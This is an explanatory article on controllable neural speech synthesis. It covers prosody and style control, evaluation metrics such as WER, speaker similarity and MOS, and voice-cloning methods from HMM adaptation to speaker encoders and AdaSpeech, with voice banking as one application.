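# Controllable speech synthesis: cloned voices, speaking styles and emotion in neural text-to-speech

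## What speech synthesis has to control and how it is judged

Text-to-speech (TTS) software turns written text into spoken audio for uses such as phone assistants, games and robots. Keiichi Tokuda of the Nagoya Institute of Technology, who has worked on speech synthesis since the 1990s, summarized what researchers want from it in a talk, *Human-like singing and talking machines* (Tokuda, 2015): systems that can speak in any person's voice, in various speaking styles and languages, with varying emphasis and with emotional expression. *Thirty Years of Progress in Speech Synthesis* (Tokuda, 2025) gives nearly the same list and adds control of timing, fillers such as "um", other nonverbal information, singing and rap.

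Almost nothing on either list concerns getting the words across, which was the older aim. According to *Expressivity and Speech Synthesis* (Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller, 2024), a system met that aim if a listener could recover the input text from the audio. Controllable speech synthesis targets the other items on Tokuda's list.

### What is said, who says it and how

The words of the sentence "Anna is driving to Leeds tonight" are its content. If a retired miner and a ten-year-old girl both read it aloud, listeners tell the two apart largely by timbre, the quality of sound that makes one person's voice recognisable. The girl can also say the sentence in different ways, with the words and the speaker staying the same. If she raises her pitch at the end, it becomes a question. She can stress "Anna" to correct somebody who thought Anna's brother was driving, or "Leeds" to correct somebody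 who thought Anna was going to York. She can read it like a newsreader, whisper it, or say it through tears.

Prosody is the pitch, timing, loudness and pauses of speech. Emphasis is the stress that makes one word stand out, and speaking style is a lasting manner of delivery, such as newsreading or casual talk. The survey *Towards Controllable Speech Synthesis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Xie, Rong and colleagues, 2024) treats prosody as the most basic thing to control and style as a higher-level one that includes tone, formality and the kind of occasion. It also lists emotion, language and acoustic surroundings, such as a park or an office, as targets.

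The layers overlap in the sound itself. Anger, for example, affects the pitch, loudness, speed and roughness of a speaker's voice. If an engineer raises the pitch to make a voice sound excited, the voice may also sound younger or like somebody else's. Xie and colleagues note that changing the pitch can affect both emotion and naturalness. Disentanglement means representing voice, style and content separately, so that one can change without the others. The survey lists this as an open problem, particularly for subtle styles such as sarcasm.

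Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller classify what a voice conveys by how long the underlying condition lasts and how constantly it shows. Age and depression both last, but age is audible in nearly every utterance, whereas a depressed person does not sound sad in every sentence. A system can therefore make a voice old by applying the same change to everything it produces, but to portray a depressed character it needs a way to choose which sentences should sound sad. Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller consider the systems of the time to have mastered the single emotional utterance, but regard personality, friendship and compassion as still elusive.

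### Why the text leaves the delivery open

Apart from the full stop, nothing in the written sentence about Anna marks a question, a stressed word or a mood. One text matches many acceptable recordings, which researchers call the one-to-many problem. It causes trouble because a TTS model learns from pairs of texts and recordings, and a simple training rule rewards it for averaging the acceptable recordings.

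Suppose the training data holds two recordings of the word "tonight" in the same setting. In one, the pitch rises to 240 hertz; in the other, it drops to 120. Models are commonly trained to minimise squared error, which is the square of the distance between the prediction and each recording, added together. A prediction of 240 gives an error of 0² + 120² = 14,400, while a prediction of 180 gives 60² + 60² = 7,200, the lowest possible total. Training therefore pushes the model towards 180 hertz, a pitch that occurs in neither recording. Over a whole sentence the rises and falls cancel out, and the speech is intelligible but dull. Hodari, Watts and King (2019) call this "average prosody" in *Using generative modelling to produce varied intonation for speech synthesis*. Averaging also blurs the fine detail of the sound. *A Survey on Neural Speech Synthesis* (2021) describes models that predict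 the average spectrogram of their data and so lose both quality and expression.

Averaging can do harm because real recordings often do not cluster around one typical value. *Revisiting Over-Smoothness in Text to Speech* (2022) plots how much energy four speech sounds carry in four frequency bands across many recordings. The plots show several separate peaks, especially at high frequencies, so an average can fall between peaks, where few real recordings lie.

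The experiment by Hodari and colleagues shows that flatness comes more from the training method than from any limit on what listeners accept. They used 6.5 hours of children's stories, read expressively by one professional speaker, and had several models generate only the pitch, copying timing and all other sound detail from natural recordings. One model followed the squared-error rule. Another was a variational autoencoder, which learns to summarise each sentence's intonation in 16 numbers, with ordinary deliveries near zero and unusual ones farther out. Lively readings were generated from random points well away from zero. Thirty listeners judged 32 sentences and found the lively readings clearly more varied than those of the squared-error model, while the test detected no difference in naturalness. Stretching the squared-error model's pitch curve by a factor of three also produced variation,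 but naturalness fell sharply. The lively readings were still flatter than the human speaker's, and the result is weak evidence about fully synthetic speech because everything except pitch was natural.

*Comparing normalizing flows and diffusion models for prosody and acoustic modelling* (2023) distinguishes two ways to keep a model from averaging over possible deliveries. Developers can give the model the missing information during training, such as the pitch and duration measured in each recording, or they can use a model that learns the distribution of possible deliveries and samples from it. As the 2021 survey points out, users can later set by hand any input the model received during training. Much of the control in the systems described in later sections began as a way to make speech less dull. Sampling also makes speech livelier, but by itself it doesn't let users choose the delivery.

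### From text to waveform

Tokuda divides speech synthesis into three stages: text analysis, acoustic modelling and waveform generation. He writes them as a chain of probabilities, in which each stage's output depends on the previous stage's output.

Text analysis determines what the words are and how they are pronounced. In "Dr Lee read 12 pages", the software has to expand "Dr" to "doctor" and "12" to "twelve", and choose the past tense of "read", which rhymes with "bed". It then converts the spelling into phonemes, the distinct speech sounds of a language. Older systems also worked out features such as syllable stress, a step that Xie and colleagues describe as slow and error-prone. Many neural systems skip the detailed analysis and pass characters or word representations directly to the next stage.

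The acoustic model turns this sequence into a description of sound, usually a mel spectrogram. A mel spectrogram shows sound energy over time and frequency, with the frequencies spaced roughly as the ear hears them. It consists of frames, short slices of time that typically start about a hundredth of a second apart. One phoneme covers several frames, so the acoustic model has to set how long each sound lasts as well as its pitch and loudness. Some newer systems instead predict codec tokens, the discrete symbols into which a neural audio codec compresses speech.

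Most of the control is applied here, through extra input alongside the text. This input may be a label such as "angry", a speaker embedding (a list of numbers representing a person's voice), a recording to imitate, or a written description of the delivery. Engineers call this conditioning. Changing the condition should change the spectrogram, even when the phonemes stay the same.

Finally, the vocoder converts the spectrogram or other compact representation into a waveform, the series of values that drives a loudspeaker. Many systems produce 24,000 values for each second of speech, so the vocoder has to supply much of the detail that the spectrogram leaves out. A few systems convert text to a waveform in a single model.

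### One step at a time or the whole utterance at once

Acoustic models generate their output in one of two ways. Write x for the text together with any conditions, and y₁, y₂, … y_T for the successive frames or tokens of speech. An autoregressive model produces them in order, and each depends on all those before it:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(y_T | y₁, …, y_T₋₁, x)

A non-autoregressive model produces the entire sequence y from x in parallel. It does not wait for y₁ before it computes y₂.

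The step-by-step method doesn't set the length of each sound in advance, because the model generates speech until it produces an end signal. This is slow, and the speech may drift because an early mistake becomes part of the input for everything after it. A parallel model is faster, but the length of its output has to be set in advance. FastSpeech, a parallel model from 2019, does this by predicting a duration for each phoneme. A user can slow the speech by multiplying all the durations by 1.2, for example. Its successor, FastSpeech 2, also predicts pitch and energy, which a user can adjust in the same way.

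Step-by-step models usually pick each token at random according to the probabilities they compute, so the same text can come out differently each time. *Evaluating Text-to-Speech Synthesis from a Large Discrete Token-based Speech Language Model* (2024) examines Bark, a model of this kind. In informal listening, the researchers found its readings of a given text more varied, but its speech could also depart considerably from the text, so they counted syllables in a transcript of the audio rather than in the script.

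Parallel generation can produce varied rather than average speech. A diffusion model, for example, starts from random noise across the whole utterance and removes it in repeated passes, so a different starting noise can give a different reading. CosyVoice, a hybrid system from 2024, generates tokens in order and then uses a parallel model to turn them into detailed sound.

### Measures that software can compute

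Word error rate (WER) checks the content. A speech recogniser transcribes the synthetic audio, and the evaluator compares the transcript with the original text:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of added words, and N the number of words in the original. If "Anna is driving to Leeds tonight" is transcribed as "Hannah is driving to Leeds late tonight", one word is wrong and one is added. The original has six words, so the WER is 2/6, or 33 per cent. For Chinese, evaluators often count characters instead of words.

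A low WER shows only that a speech recogniser could make out the words. Monotone speech can have a WER of zero, and so can a reading that stresses the wrong word. The recogniser also makes its own mistakes, and "Hannah" may be one of them. Whispered or sobbing speech can raise the WER even when the user asked for a whisper or a sob.

Speaker similarity checks the voice. Software computes a speaker embedding for the synthetic recording and another for a genuine recording of the person, then takes the cosine of the angle between them:

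similarity = (e₁ · e₂) / (‖e₁‖ × ‖e₂‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom line divides this total by the lengths of the lists, so that only their direction matters. Real embeddings usually contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. For (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), the top line is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Each list has length 1, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the similarity is also 0.96. The similarity is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

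A similarity score depends on the software that computed the embeddings, so scores from different software are not comparable. Nor does a score of 0.96 mean that the copy has captured 96 per cent of the voice. The embedding software generally comes from speaker verification, where the task is to decide whether two recordings belong to one person. *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry* (2026) notes that verification requires a yes-or-no answer, while people hear degrees of likeness. Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, found that widely used embeddings capture mainly timbre and pitch range and neglect rhythm, so a clone with the right timbre but somebody else's pacing could score well.

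### Measures that need listeners

The most common listening test yields a mean opinion score (MOS). Listeners hear one recording at a time and rate it as bad, poor, fair, good or excellent, scored from 1 to 5. The MOS is the average of these scores. In a variant for cloning, listeners hear two clips and rate how alike the speakers sound, again from 1 to 5.

Listening-test scores depend heavily on how the organisers run the test. The protocol in *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026) uses anonymous file names to hide the origin of each clip, shuffles the order and repeats some clips to check whether listeners rate them consistently. It sets a minimum of twelve listeners for a pilot and requires a warning that results are preliminary if there are fewer than sixteen. It also tells listeners to rate how natural the speech sounds "regardless of any content errors or mispronunciations". A mean opinion score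 (MOS) obtained this way does not measure whether the delivery suits the sentence, and correctness has to be measured separately.

A MOS can hide disagreement among listeners. Ratings of 5, 5, 5, 4 and 1 average 4, and so do five ratings of 4, though one listener in the first group gave the lowest possible rating. Scores from separate tests are also hard to compare. If one company reports 4.5 for its system and a rival reports 4.4 from its own test, the difference may well mean nothing. *Position* (2025), a paper on responsible evaluation of TTS, lists listener bias, context, playback equipment and the listener's mood that day among the influences on a rating. It adds that scores bunch near the top now that many systems sound good. *MUSHRA-1S* (2025) argues that listeners cannot mark down a small flaw because the scale has only five coarse steps and the test provides no reference recording.

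Direct comparison is more sensitive. In a blind preference test, listeners hear two versions of the same sentence without knowing which system made each, and choose the one they prefer. A system's score is the share of listeners who chose it. In an ABX test, listeners also hear a reference recording and choose the version closer to it. In a comparison MOS test, listeners also rate the size of the difference. *TTSDS2* (2025) uses a seven-point scale, from −3 if A sounds much worse than B to +3 if A sounds much better.

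With more than two systems, the organisers have to turn many paired results into one ranking. Hodari and colleagues did so by giving each system a position on a line and choosing the positions whose gaps best fit the margins in the votes. If A beats B by 60 votes to 40, B beats C by 60 to 40, and A beats C by only 55 to 45, the margins are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. No three points on a line can match all of these, since the first two margins would put A 0.4 ahead of C. The best compromise in terms of squared error puts A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at −0.1. This keeps the order right, but it makes the gaps from A to B and from B to C too small, at 0.1 each, and the gap from A to C too large, at 0.2. In their data, too, the sizes of the margins did not always agree with one another, although the overall order held.

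The fitted gap between A and C is 0.2, twice their margin in the votes, while the fitted gap between A and B is 0.1, half their margin in the votes.

Public leaderboards apply the same idea to votes from visitors. Many report the results as Elo ratings, which are also used in chess and where only the difference between two ratings matters. A system rated d points above another is expected to win a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons. A lead of 100 points corresponds to about 64 per cent of votes, and a lead of 20 points to about 53 per cent.

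This kind of ranking is relative, so the top system may still sound poor. The ranking also depends on which sentences were used, who voted and what they were asked. If listeners are asked only which recording they prefer, a warm, clear voice can win without resembling the person it should copy or following the instructions given.

Listening tests are slow and expensive, so developers often use software to predict the ratings. These predictions are a weak guide for strong systems. *Iterate to Differentiate* (2026) reports that the scores of leading systems lie within about 2 per cent of one another on every automatic measure it examined, and errors in the measuring software can easily be larger than that. It also compared each measure's ranking of the systems with that of human listeners, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Speaker similarity scored 0.68, character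 accuracy 0.48, and two predictors of listener ratings 0.46 and 0.25.

Expressive delivery is harder still to score by machine. Xie and colleagues compared human ratings of expressiveness for 96 synthetic recordings with the scores of two established quality predictors, and found correlations of −0.03 for NISQA and −0.17 for UTMOS. They then had Gemini, Google's multimodal language model, rate the recordings. Its ratings had a correlation with the human ones of 0.14 for expressiveness and 0.12 for how well the speech followed its instructions. They regard the approach as promising, but a correlation of 0.14 accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in listeners' ratings. Human listeners are therefore still needed to check whether a system delivers a line as directed.

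## Copying a new speaker: fine-tuning and speaker embeddings

Training a neural TTS model from scratch on one speaker takes about 20 hours of recordings, or about 20 minutes per speaker when 108 speakers share a model, according to Arık, Chen and colleagues (2018) in *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples*. Most people whose voice somebody wants to copy have recorded far less, so developers start from a model that can already speak and change only the part that makes one speaker sound different from another. Making that part larger can bring the copy closer to the person, but it takes more recordings to set its values and more memory to store each voice.

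### Moving an average voice towards one person

Developers adapted speech models to new speakers before neural networks became standard, using hidden Markov models (HMMs). Tokuda, Nankaku and colleagues (2013), in *Speech Synthesis Based on Hidden Markov Models*, call flexibility in changing speakers, emotions and styles the main advantage of these statistical models. The rival method, unit selection, produced high-quality speech by joining pieces of recordings, but every new speaker had to record a very large corpus (Yamagishi, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2009, *Analysis of Speaker Adaptation Algorithms for HMM-Based Speech Synthesis*).

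An HMM divides each phoneme into a few successive states. For each state, it stores the mean and variance of the state's duration and of several measurements of the sound, including spectrum and pitch. To speak a sentence, the software joins the states in order and generates a smooth track of measurements that stays close to the means, so changing the means changes the voice.

Engineers start with an average voice trained on recordings of several people. Simply pooling the recordings would blur the model, because its variances would include the differences between speakers. Speaker-adaptive training reduces this blurring by treating each speaker as a transformed version of one common voice. It estimates the transforms and the common voice together, so that the transforms account for the differences.

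To copy a new person, the software applies an affine transform to the means:

new mean = A × old mean + b

A is a matrix that stretches and mixes the measurements, and b is a list of amounts to add to them. The software chooses the A and b that make the new speaker's recordings most probable. The method came from speech recognition, where engineers used it to adapt a recogniser to the person talking.

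An example with pitch alone shows what the transform can do with very little speech. Suppose the average voice has mean pitches of 150, 170 and 180 hertz for three states, and the new speaker's recordings contain only the first two, at 200 and 230 hertz. The transform that fits both has A = 1.5 and b = −25, since 1.5 × 150 − 25 = 200 and 1.5 × 170 − 25 = 230. Applied to the third state, it gives 1.5 × 180 − 25 = 245 hertz, for a sound that the speaker never recorded. (Real systems use the logarithm of the pitch.)

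This is why a few minutes of speech sufficed. The system in *Robust Speaker-Adaptive HMM-Based Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (Yamagishi, Nose and colleagues, 2009) contained over ten million Gaussian distributions, too many to re-estimate from a short recording. It described the spectrum at each moment with 25 numbers, so one transform needed 25 × 25 entries for A and 25 for b, or 650 in total. Six minutes of speech, measured every five milliseconds, yields 72,000 frames for estimating them.

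Using a single transform for all sounds is crude, however. *Statistical Modeling in Continuous Speech Recognition (CSR)* (2013) describes how, as the recordings grow, engineers sort the distributions into groups and give each group its own transform. For instance, all the distributions for one phoneme might share a transform, according to *Adaptation Algorithms for Neural Network-Based Speech Recognition* (2020). The 2009 system first estimated one transform for all the distributions and then used it as the starting assumption for smaller groups, so a group with little data stayed near the overall transform.

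Tamura, Masuko and colleagues (2001), in *Text-to-speech synthesis with arbitrary speaker's voice from average voice*, had already reported that a few sentences were enough to adapt both the sound of a voice and its prosody. Yamagishi and colleagues used about 100 utterances, or six minutes of speech, and many listeners found the result more natural than speech from a system trained only on 30 minutes of the target speaker. This finding is about naturalness, not likeness to the speaker. They attribute it to the amount of data used to build the average voice. Because that voice already contains most of what a system needs to produce speech, the new recordings have to supply only what is particular to the person.

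Moving only the means also fails to capture how much a speaker's pitch and rhythm vary. Yamagishi and colleagues argue that a system cannot mimic someone livelier than the average voice without adapting the variances too, and their method uses the same matrix for both. HMM speech also sounded muffled because the generated tracks stayed too close to the means. In tests of the 2009 system, the largest single improvement came from a technique that kept the generated tracks as variable as the target speaker's real speech.

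### A speaker as a list of numbers

Adapting a neural network to a new speaker also requires choosing how much of it to change. *Scaling and bias codes for modeling speaker-adaptive DNN-based speech synthesis systems* (2018) relates the affine transforms to two neural methods. One uses a whole layer specific to each speaker, which has so many parameters that the result is unstable when recordings are scarce. The other gives the network a short code that identifies the speaker. This works better with little data, but doesn't seem to improve when data is plentiful.

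A speaker embedding is a short code for a speaker's voice. In a multi-speaker TTS model, each training speaker's embedding starts as a list of random numbers. Training compares the generated spectrogram with the real one and adjusts both the network's shared weights and the speaker's embedding to reduce the error. The shared weights come to hold what all the speakers have in common, such as how to pronounce words, while the embeddings hold the differences. Speakers with the same gender or accent tend to end up with similar embeddings, even though nobody has labelled them by gender or accent.

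A speaker who wasn't in the training data has no embedding, the list of numbers that represents a voice. Developers can find one by fine-tuning, or train a second network, called a speaker encoder, to compute it from a recording.

### Baidu's comparison of three methods

Arık and colleagues, at the Chinese company Baidu, compared these options on the same base model. They trained it on 820 hours of speech from 2,484 people in LibriSpeech, a collection made for speech recognition. They then cloned the 108 speakers of another collection, VCTK, from between one and ten recordings each in the listening tests. With W for the model's shared weights and e for the speaker embedding, the three methods are:

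- Whole-model fine-tuning adjusts both W and e until the output matches the new speaker's recordings.
- Embedding-only fine-tuning keeps W fixed and adjusts e alone.
- Speaker encoding keeps W fixed and computes e directly from the audio.

The encoder needs only the audio, but both kinds of fine-tuning also need the text of each recording, because the model has to speak the same words before the software can measure the error.

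When the researchers trained the encoder together with the TTS model from the start, it tended to produce an average voice for every speaker, which was the easiest way to keep the total error low. So they trained the TTS model first, took the embeddings it had learned for its own speakers, and trained the encoder to predict these from recordings. In one variant, they then trained the two networks together for a while so that the TTS model could learn to compensate for the encoder's errors. This extra training happened once, before any cloning.

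Listeners recruited online rated naturalness from 1 to 5 and likeness to the target speaker from 1 to 4. In the table, the first score in each pair is for one recording and the second is for ten.

| Method | Numbers stored per speaker | Time to clone | Naturalness | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-model fine-tuning | about 25 million | 0.5 to 5 minutes | 2.32 → 3.16 | 2.59 → 3.16 |
| Embedding-only fine-tuning | 128 | about 8 hours | 2.27 → 2.67 | 2.66 → 2.95 |
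| Encoder | 512 | 1.5 to 3.5 seconds | 2.76 → 2.79 | 2.48 → 2.85 |
| Encoder, after joint training | 512 | 1.5 to 3.5 seconds | 2.93 → 2.99 | 2.59 → 2.77 |

Adjusting the embedding's 128 numbers took hours, compared with minutes for adjusting 25 million, because the embedding needed far more rounds of adjustment to settle when everything else was fixed.

With a single recording, the encoder gave the most natural speech, and differences in likeness to the speaker were small. Fine-tuning 25 million values on one sentence risks overfitting, where the model learns the peculiarities of that recording instead of the voice, so the researchers had to stop training early. With ten recordings, fine-tuning the whole model gave the best naturalness and likeness, while the encoder's naturalness hardly changed.

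A second experiment shows the limit of the embedding more clearly. Arık and colleagues trained a model on 84 VCTK speakers and cloned 16 others. Fine-tuning the whole model raised the likeness score from 2.55 with one recording to 3.14 with a hundred, while fine-tuning only the embedding brought no improvement (2.42 with one recording and 2.37 with a hundred). They conclude that part of what distinguishes speakers lies in the shared weights, which embedding-only fine-tuning leaves unchanged. The small number of training speakers probably made this worse, since 84 embeddings gave the model little basis for generalising to new ones.

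The absolute scores are low. Real recordings got 4.66 for naturalness and the base model only 2.61, partly because the researchers used Griffin-Lim, a simple vocoder with no neural network. Whole-model fine-tuning could beat the base model because the VCTK recordings were cleaner than the training data. Small differences in the table mean little, because some scores vary erratically: whole-model naturalness went from 2.98 with three recordings to 2.67 with five and 3.16 with ten. On likeness, two real recordings of the same person scored 3.91 and recordings of different people scored 1.52. The best clone's score was about two thirds of the way from the lower figure to the higher one.

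### Google's system and the verification encoder

Baidu's encoder could learn only from the speakers its TTS model was trained on, since it had to predict their embeddings. A few months later, *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang et al., 2018) removed this restriction by training the encoder on a separate task, speaker verification. This task requires no transcripts and works with noisy recordings, so the researchers at Google could use 36 million voice-search recordings from 18,000 people.

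The encoder processes a mel spectrogram frame by frame through three recurrent layers, which carry information forward from earlier frames. It outputs a vector of 256 numbers, scaled to length 1. To embed a longer recording, the software cuts it into overlapping windows of 0.8 seconds, computes a vector for each window and averages the vectors.

The loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce, comes from Wan, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Generalized End-to-End Loss for Speaker Verification*. In their set-up, each training step takes ten utterances from each of 64 speakers. The software computes an embedding for every utterance and averages each speaker's embeddings into a centroid, a kind of voiceprint. It then compares each utterance's embedding e with the centroid c_k of every speaker k:

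S_k = w × cos(e, c_k) + b

Training also adjusts w and b, two single numbers that set the scale. In the version of the loss that worked slightly better for free speech, the loss for one utterance is

L = −S_own + log(exp(S_1) + exp(S_2) + … + exp(S_64))

where S_own is the score against the utterance's true speaker. The loss is small when that score is well above all the others. Take w = 10 and b = −5, the starting values that Wan and colleagues recommend, and only three speakers. If the utterance has a cosine of 0.5 with its own speaker's centroid and 0.4 and 0.1 with the others, the scores are 0, −1 and −4, and the loss is about 0.33. If training moves the cosines to 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the scores become 3, −2 and −4, and the loss falls to about 0.008.

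The software leaves the utterance under comparison out of the true speaker's centroid, because otherwise the embedding would partly be compared with itself. Since a speaker's words differ from one utterance to the next, the network can reduce the loss only by learning what stays constant in that person's speech.

The TTS model is a version of Tacotron 2, Google's step-by-step acoustic model. One part turns the phonemes into a sequence of vectors, and an attention mechanism selects which ones to use for each new frame of the spectrogram. Jia and colleagues attach the speaker's 256 numbers to every vector, so that information about the voice is available at every phoneme. During training, the speaker encoder stays fixed and computes the embedding from the same recording that the model has to reproduce. A vocoder trained on many speakers converts the spectrogram into a waveform. It receives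 no embedding, because the spectrogram already contains the details of the voice.

To clone a voice without further training, the user supplies a few seconds of speech, with no transcript. The encoder computes the embedding, and the other two networks generate new speech in that voice.

### How close the copies came

Jia and colleagues trained one TTS model on VCTK and another on LibriSpeech, then tested each on speakers from its training data and on new speakers. Both scales run from 1 to 5.

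| | VCTK | LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness, seen speakers | 4.07 | 3.89 |
| Naturalness, new speakers | 4.20 | 4.12 |
| Likeness, seen speakers | 4.22 | 3.28 |
| Likeness, new speakers | 3.28 | 3.03 |
| Likeness, two real recordings of one person | 4.67 | 4.33 |
| Likeness, two real people of the same gender | 2.25 | 1.83 |

Clones of new speakers sounded slightly more natural than clones of familiar ones, but they were only a partial likeness. On both collections, their likeness scores were a little under halfway from the score for a different person of the same gender to the score for the real speaker. Jia and colleagues found that the clones matched the speaker's gender, pitch and broad resonances but lost finer points, such as characteristic prosody. Accent also lowered the VCTK scores, because the encoder was trained only on North American speech, most VCTK speakers are British,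 and the system sometimes gave them a different accent. The test covered only 10 or 11 new speakers per collection, and results varied between them. One speaker's clone came within 0.1 points of her real recordings for naturalness, while another's fell half a point short.

Speech in new speakers' voices surprisingly sounded more natural, which the researchers attribute to the randomly chosen reference clips. The synthetic speech sometimes imitated a clip's intonation as well as its voice, so a dull or uneven clip could spoil the result. The embedding should represent only the speaker, but it evidently carries some prosody too. Training may encourage this because the embedding always comes from the recording that the model is trained to reproduce, so any information about its delivery helps. Jia and colleagues suggest taking the embedding from a different recording of the same person.

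They also varied the number of people in the encoder's training data, keeping the TTS model's training data the same. With about 1,200 speakers, likeness for new voices was 2.23. It rose to 2.43 with 2,400 speakers, 2.54 with 8,400 and 3.03 with 18,000. The number of speakers may not explain all of this improvement. The last step brought the largest gain, but it also replaced public collections of little more than a million recordings with Google's 36 million. The two smallest encoders also had a smaller network and produced 64 numbers instead of 256.

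The separately trained encoder's advantage came from the extra data it could use. When the researchers trained an encoder jointly with the TTS model on the same 1,200 speakers, likeness for new voices was 2.44, or 2.12 if they added a penalty for confusing speakers. The separately trained encoder scored 2.23, between those two results.

The TTS model itself must also be trained on many voices, or it may fail to reproduce a new voice even when the embedding describes that voice well. When the model trained on VCTK, with about 100 speakers, was used to copy LibriSpeech speakers, likeness fell to 1.82. Two different people of the same gender score 1.83 on LibriSpeech, so the copying had essentially failed. With the same encoder, a TTS model trained on 1,200 LibriSpeech speakers reached 2.77 when copying VCTK speakers.

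### Fine-tuning a small part of the model

By 2018 developers could choose between a large, faithful copy of a voice and a small, rougher one. Size matters for a company that serves many customers, because a million custom voices of 100 megabytes each would fill 100 terabytes. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2021) use this example in *AdaSpeech* to argue for smaller copies, but they give the total as 100 petabytes, which is a thousand times too high.

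AdaSpeech, a Microsoft system built on FastSpeech 2, changes a part of the network called layer normalisation. Inside each layer, a sound is represented by a list of numbers x, here 256 of them. Layer normalisation subtracts their mean μ, divides by their spread σ, and then rescales and shifts the result:

LN(x) = γ × (x − μ)/σ + β

The scale γ and the shift β are lists of 256 numbers each. Compared with the large matrices elsewhere in the network they are tiny, but they affect everything that passes through the layer. In an ordinary model they are the same for every speaker. Conditional layer normalisation computes them from the speaker embedding E, with two small matrices:

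γ = E × W_γ and β = E × W_β

AdaSpeech's method resembles the affine transform of the HMM systems. Both copy a voice by scaling and shifting values that a model has learned from many other people. AdaSpeech scales and shifts each of the network's internal values separately.

For a new speaker, the software fine-tunes E and the two matrices at each of nine places in the decoder, the part that produces the spectrogram. These make up about 1.2 million of the model's 31 million numbers. E no longer changes after fine-tuning, so the software can calculate each γ and β once and discard the matrices. It then has to store only 9 × 2 × 256 + 256 = 4,864 numbers for each voice. At four bytes per number, a million voices would need less than 20 gigabytes.

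Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on 20 sentences per speaker, about one minute of speech. For VCTK speakers, AdaSpeech scored 3.39 for naturalness and 3.96 for likeness. Fine-tuning the whole decoder, which has 14.1 million parameters per speaker, scored 3.35 and 3.90, but these differences are too small to be meaningful. A simpler model with only the embedding fine-tuned scored 2.36 and 3.34. Quality dropped quickly with fewer than ten sentences.

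Conditional layer normalisation probably explains only part of AdaSpeech's one-point lead in naturalness over the embedding-only model. AdaSpeech also has encoders that capture the recording conditions and delivery of each utterance and each phoneme, so that the model doesn't learn room noise as part of the voice. When the researchers kept these encoders but removed conditional layer normalisation and fine-tuned only the embedding, listeners rated the result 0.14 points worse in a direct comparison. Removing the phoneme-level encoder instead made it 0.21 points worse. Scores from direct comparisons and naturalness ratings are not interchangeable, but most of the one-point lead must come from something other than the normalisation.

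Recording conditions also affected how well the embedding-only model worked. For speakers from the collection that supplied the training data, it scored 4.00 for likeness, close to AdaSpeech's 4.13, and it fell well behind only on speakers from other collections. The few numbers in a speaker embedding may be enough for a voice that resembles the training data and was recorded in a similar way, but adapting to a customer with a different microphone and room requires changing more of the model.

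Later work combined the two approaches. *AdaSpeech 4* (2022) computes the scales and shifts from a reference recording, without fine-tuning, and applies them in the part of the network that processes the phonemes as well as in the decoder.

### Custom voices and the case for more recording

Commercial services have asked for much more than one minute of speech. Microsoft said in an undated announcement that its Custom Neural Voice service required 300 to 2,000 sentences from a voice actor, or about 30 minutes to 3 hours of speech. Customers had to apply for access, and used the service for brand voices, game characters and call centres. A company that will use one voice for years can spend an afternoon recording it, and an odd-sounding sentence matters more to the company than to a researcher.

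The same announcement introduced a feature that let a customer add up to ten preset styles, such as cheerful, sad or whispering, to a voice trained only on ordinary speech. The system took the delivery from other speakers and kept the timbre of the customer's voice, so the actor didn't have to record each style separately.

Fine-tuning remains attractive where good recordings are plentiful and the copy has to be very close. Will Styler, a linguist who teaches speech technology at the University of California, San Diego, makes this argument in his 2024 lecture *TTS Voice Adaptation*. He recommends training or fine-tuning for a near-perfect copy because it can fit every part of the model to the person, including timing and pronunciation. He adds that more audio improves a fine-tuned voice but not an embedding. In Baidu's results, however, more audio improved both, though it helped the fine-tuned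 model much more. The encoder's likeness score rose from 2.48 with one recording to 2.85 with ten.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own system, where developers have to adapt the model to benefit from more than a few seconds of reference speech. Systems that clone from a prompt without an explicit embedding, which a later section covers, don't reduce a speaker to one short list of numbers. But they also leave the model's weights unchanged, so anything the sample doesn't reveal about the person has to come from what the model learned from other people. Three hours of recordings, unlike a few seconds, can show how somebody asks questions, reads numbers and pronounces the names of a company's products.

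An encoder is the better choice when many people each want a voice immediately, or when only a short, untranscribed clip exists. It is also easier to misuse, because anyone with such a clip can immediately copy the voice without the speaker's help.

### Voices for people who are losing their speech

These methods may be most valuable for people who lose their speech to illness or surgery. Many can still type or select words on a screen, and a TTS system reads the words aloud, traditionally in a stock voice. Voice banking means recording a person while they can still speak, so that the system can later use their own voice.

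Somebody who tires quickly or is short of breath may be unable to record three hours of speech for voice banking. The six minutes that an average-voice system needed and the one minute used for AdaSpeech are more manageable. Fine-tuning also suits voice banking because the person reads known sentences, so transcripts already exist. The person can then wait several minutes or even hours for the computer to build the voice.

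Some people lose their speech suddenly, or learn about voice banking too late. Jia and colleagues name them among the intended users of their system, since people who have lost their voice cannot provide many new training examples. The only recordings left may be old voicemails or family videos. A speaker encoder can use these because it needs only a few seconds of speech, requires no transcript and was trained on noisy recordings.

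The 2018 likeness scores suggest how much a voice rebuilt in this way would have lacked. The listeners in that test compared the voices of strangers. A husband or daughter would probably be harder to satisfy, and would miss the accent and characteristic intonation that Jia and colleagues found their system lost.

If the illness has already slurred a patient's speech when the recordings are made, a faithful copy will be slurred too. The older statistical systems store spectrum, pitch and duration separately, so an engineer could in principle adapt the spectrum and pitch to the patient and keep the average voice's timing. The result would copy the recordings less exactly, but it might be closer to how the person used to sound.

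## Learning speaking styles from recordings: Google's style tokens

In the cloning tests by Jia and colleagues, the synthetic speech sometimes copied a reference clip's intonation as well as its voice, although the system was not designed to do this. Earlier, in March 2018, Google's Tacotron team had published two papers on copying delivery deliberately. Both extend Tacotron, the predecessor of the model that Jia and colleagues used.

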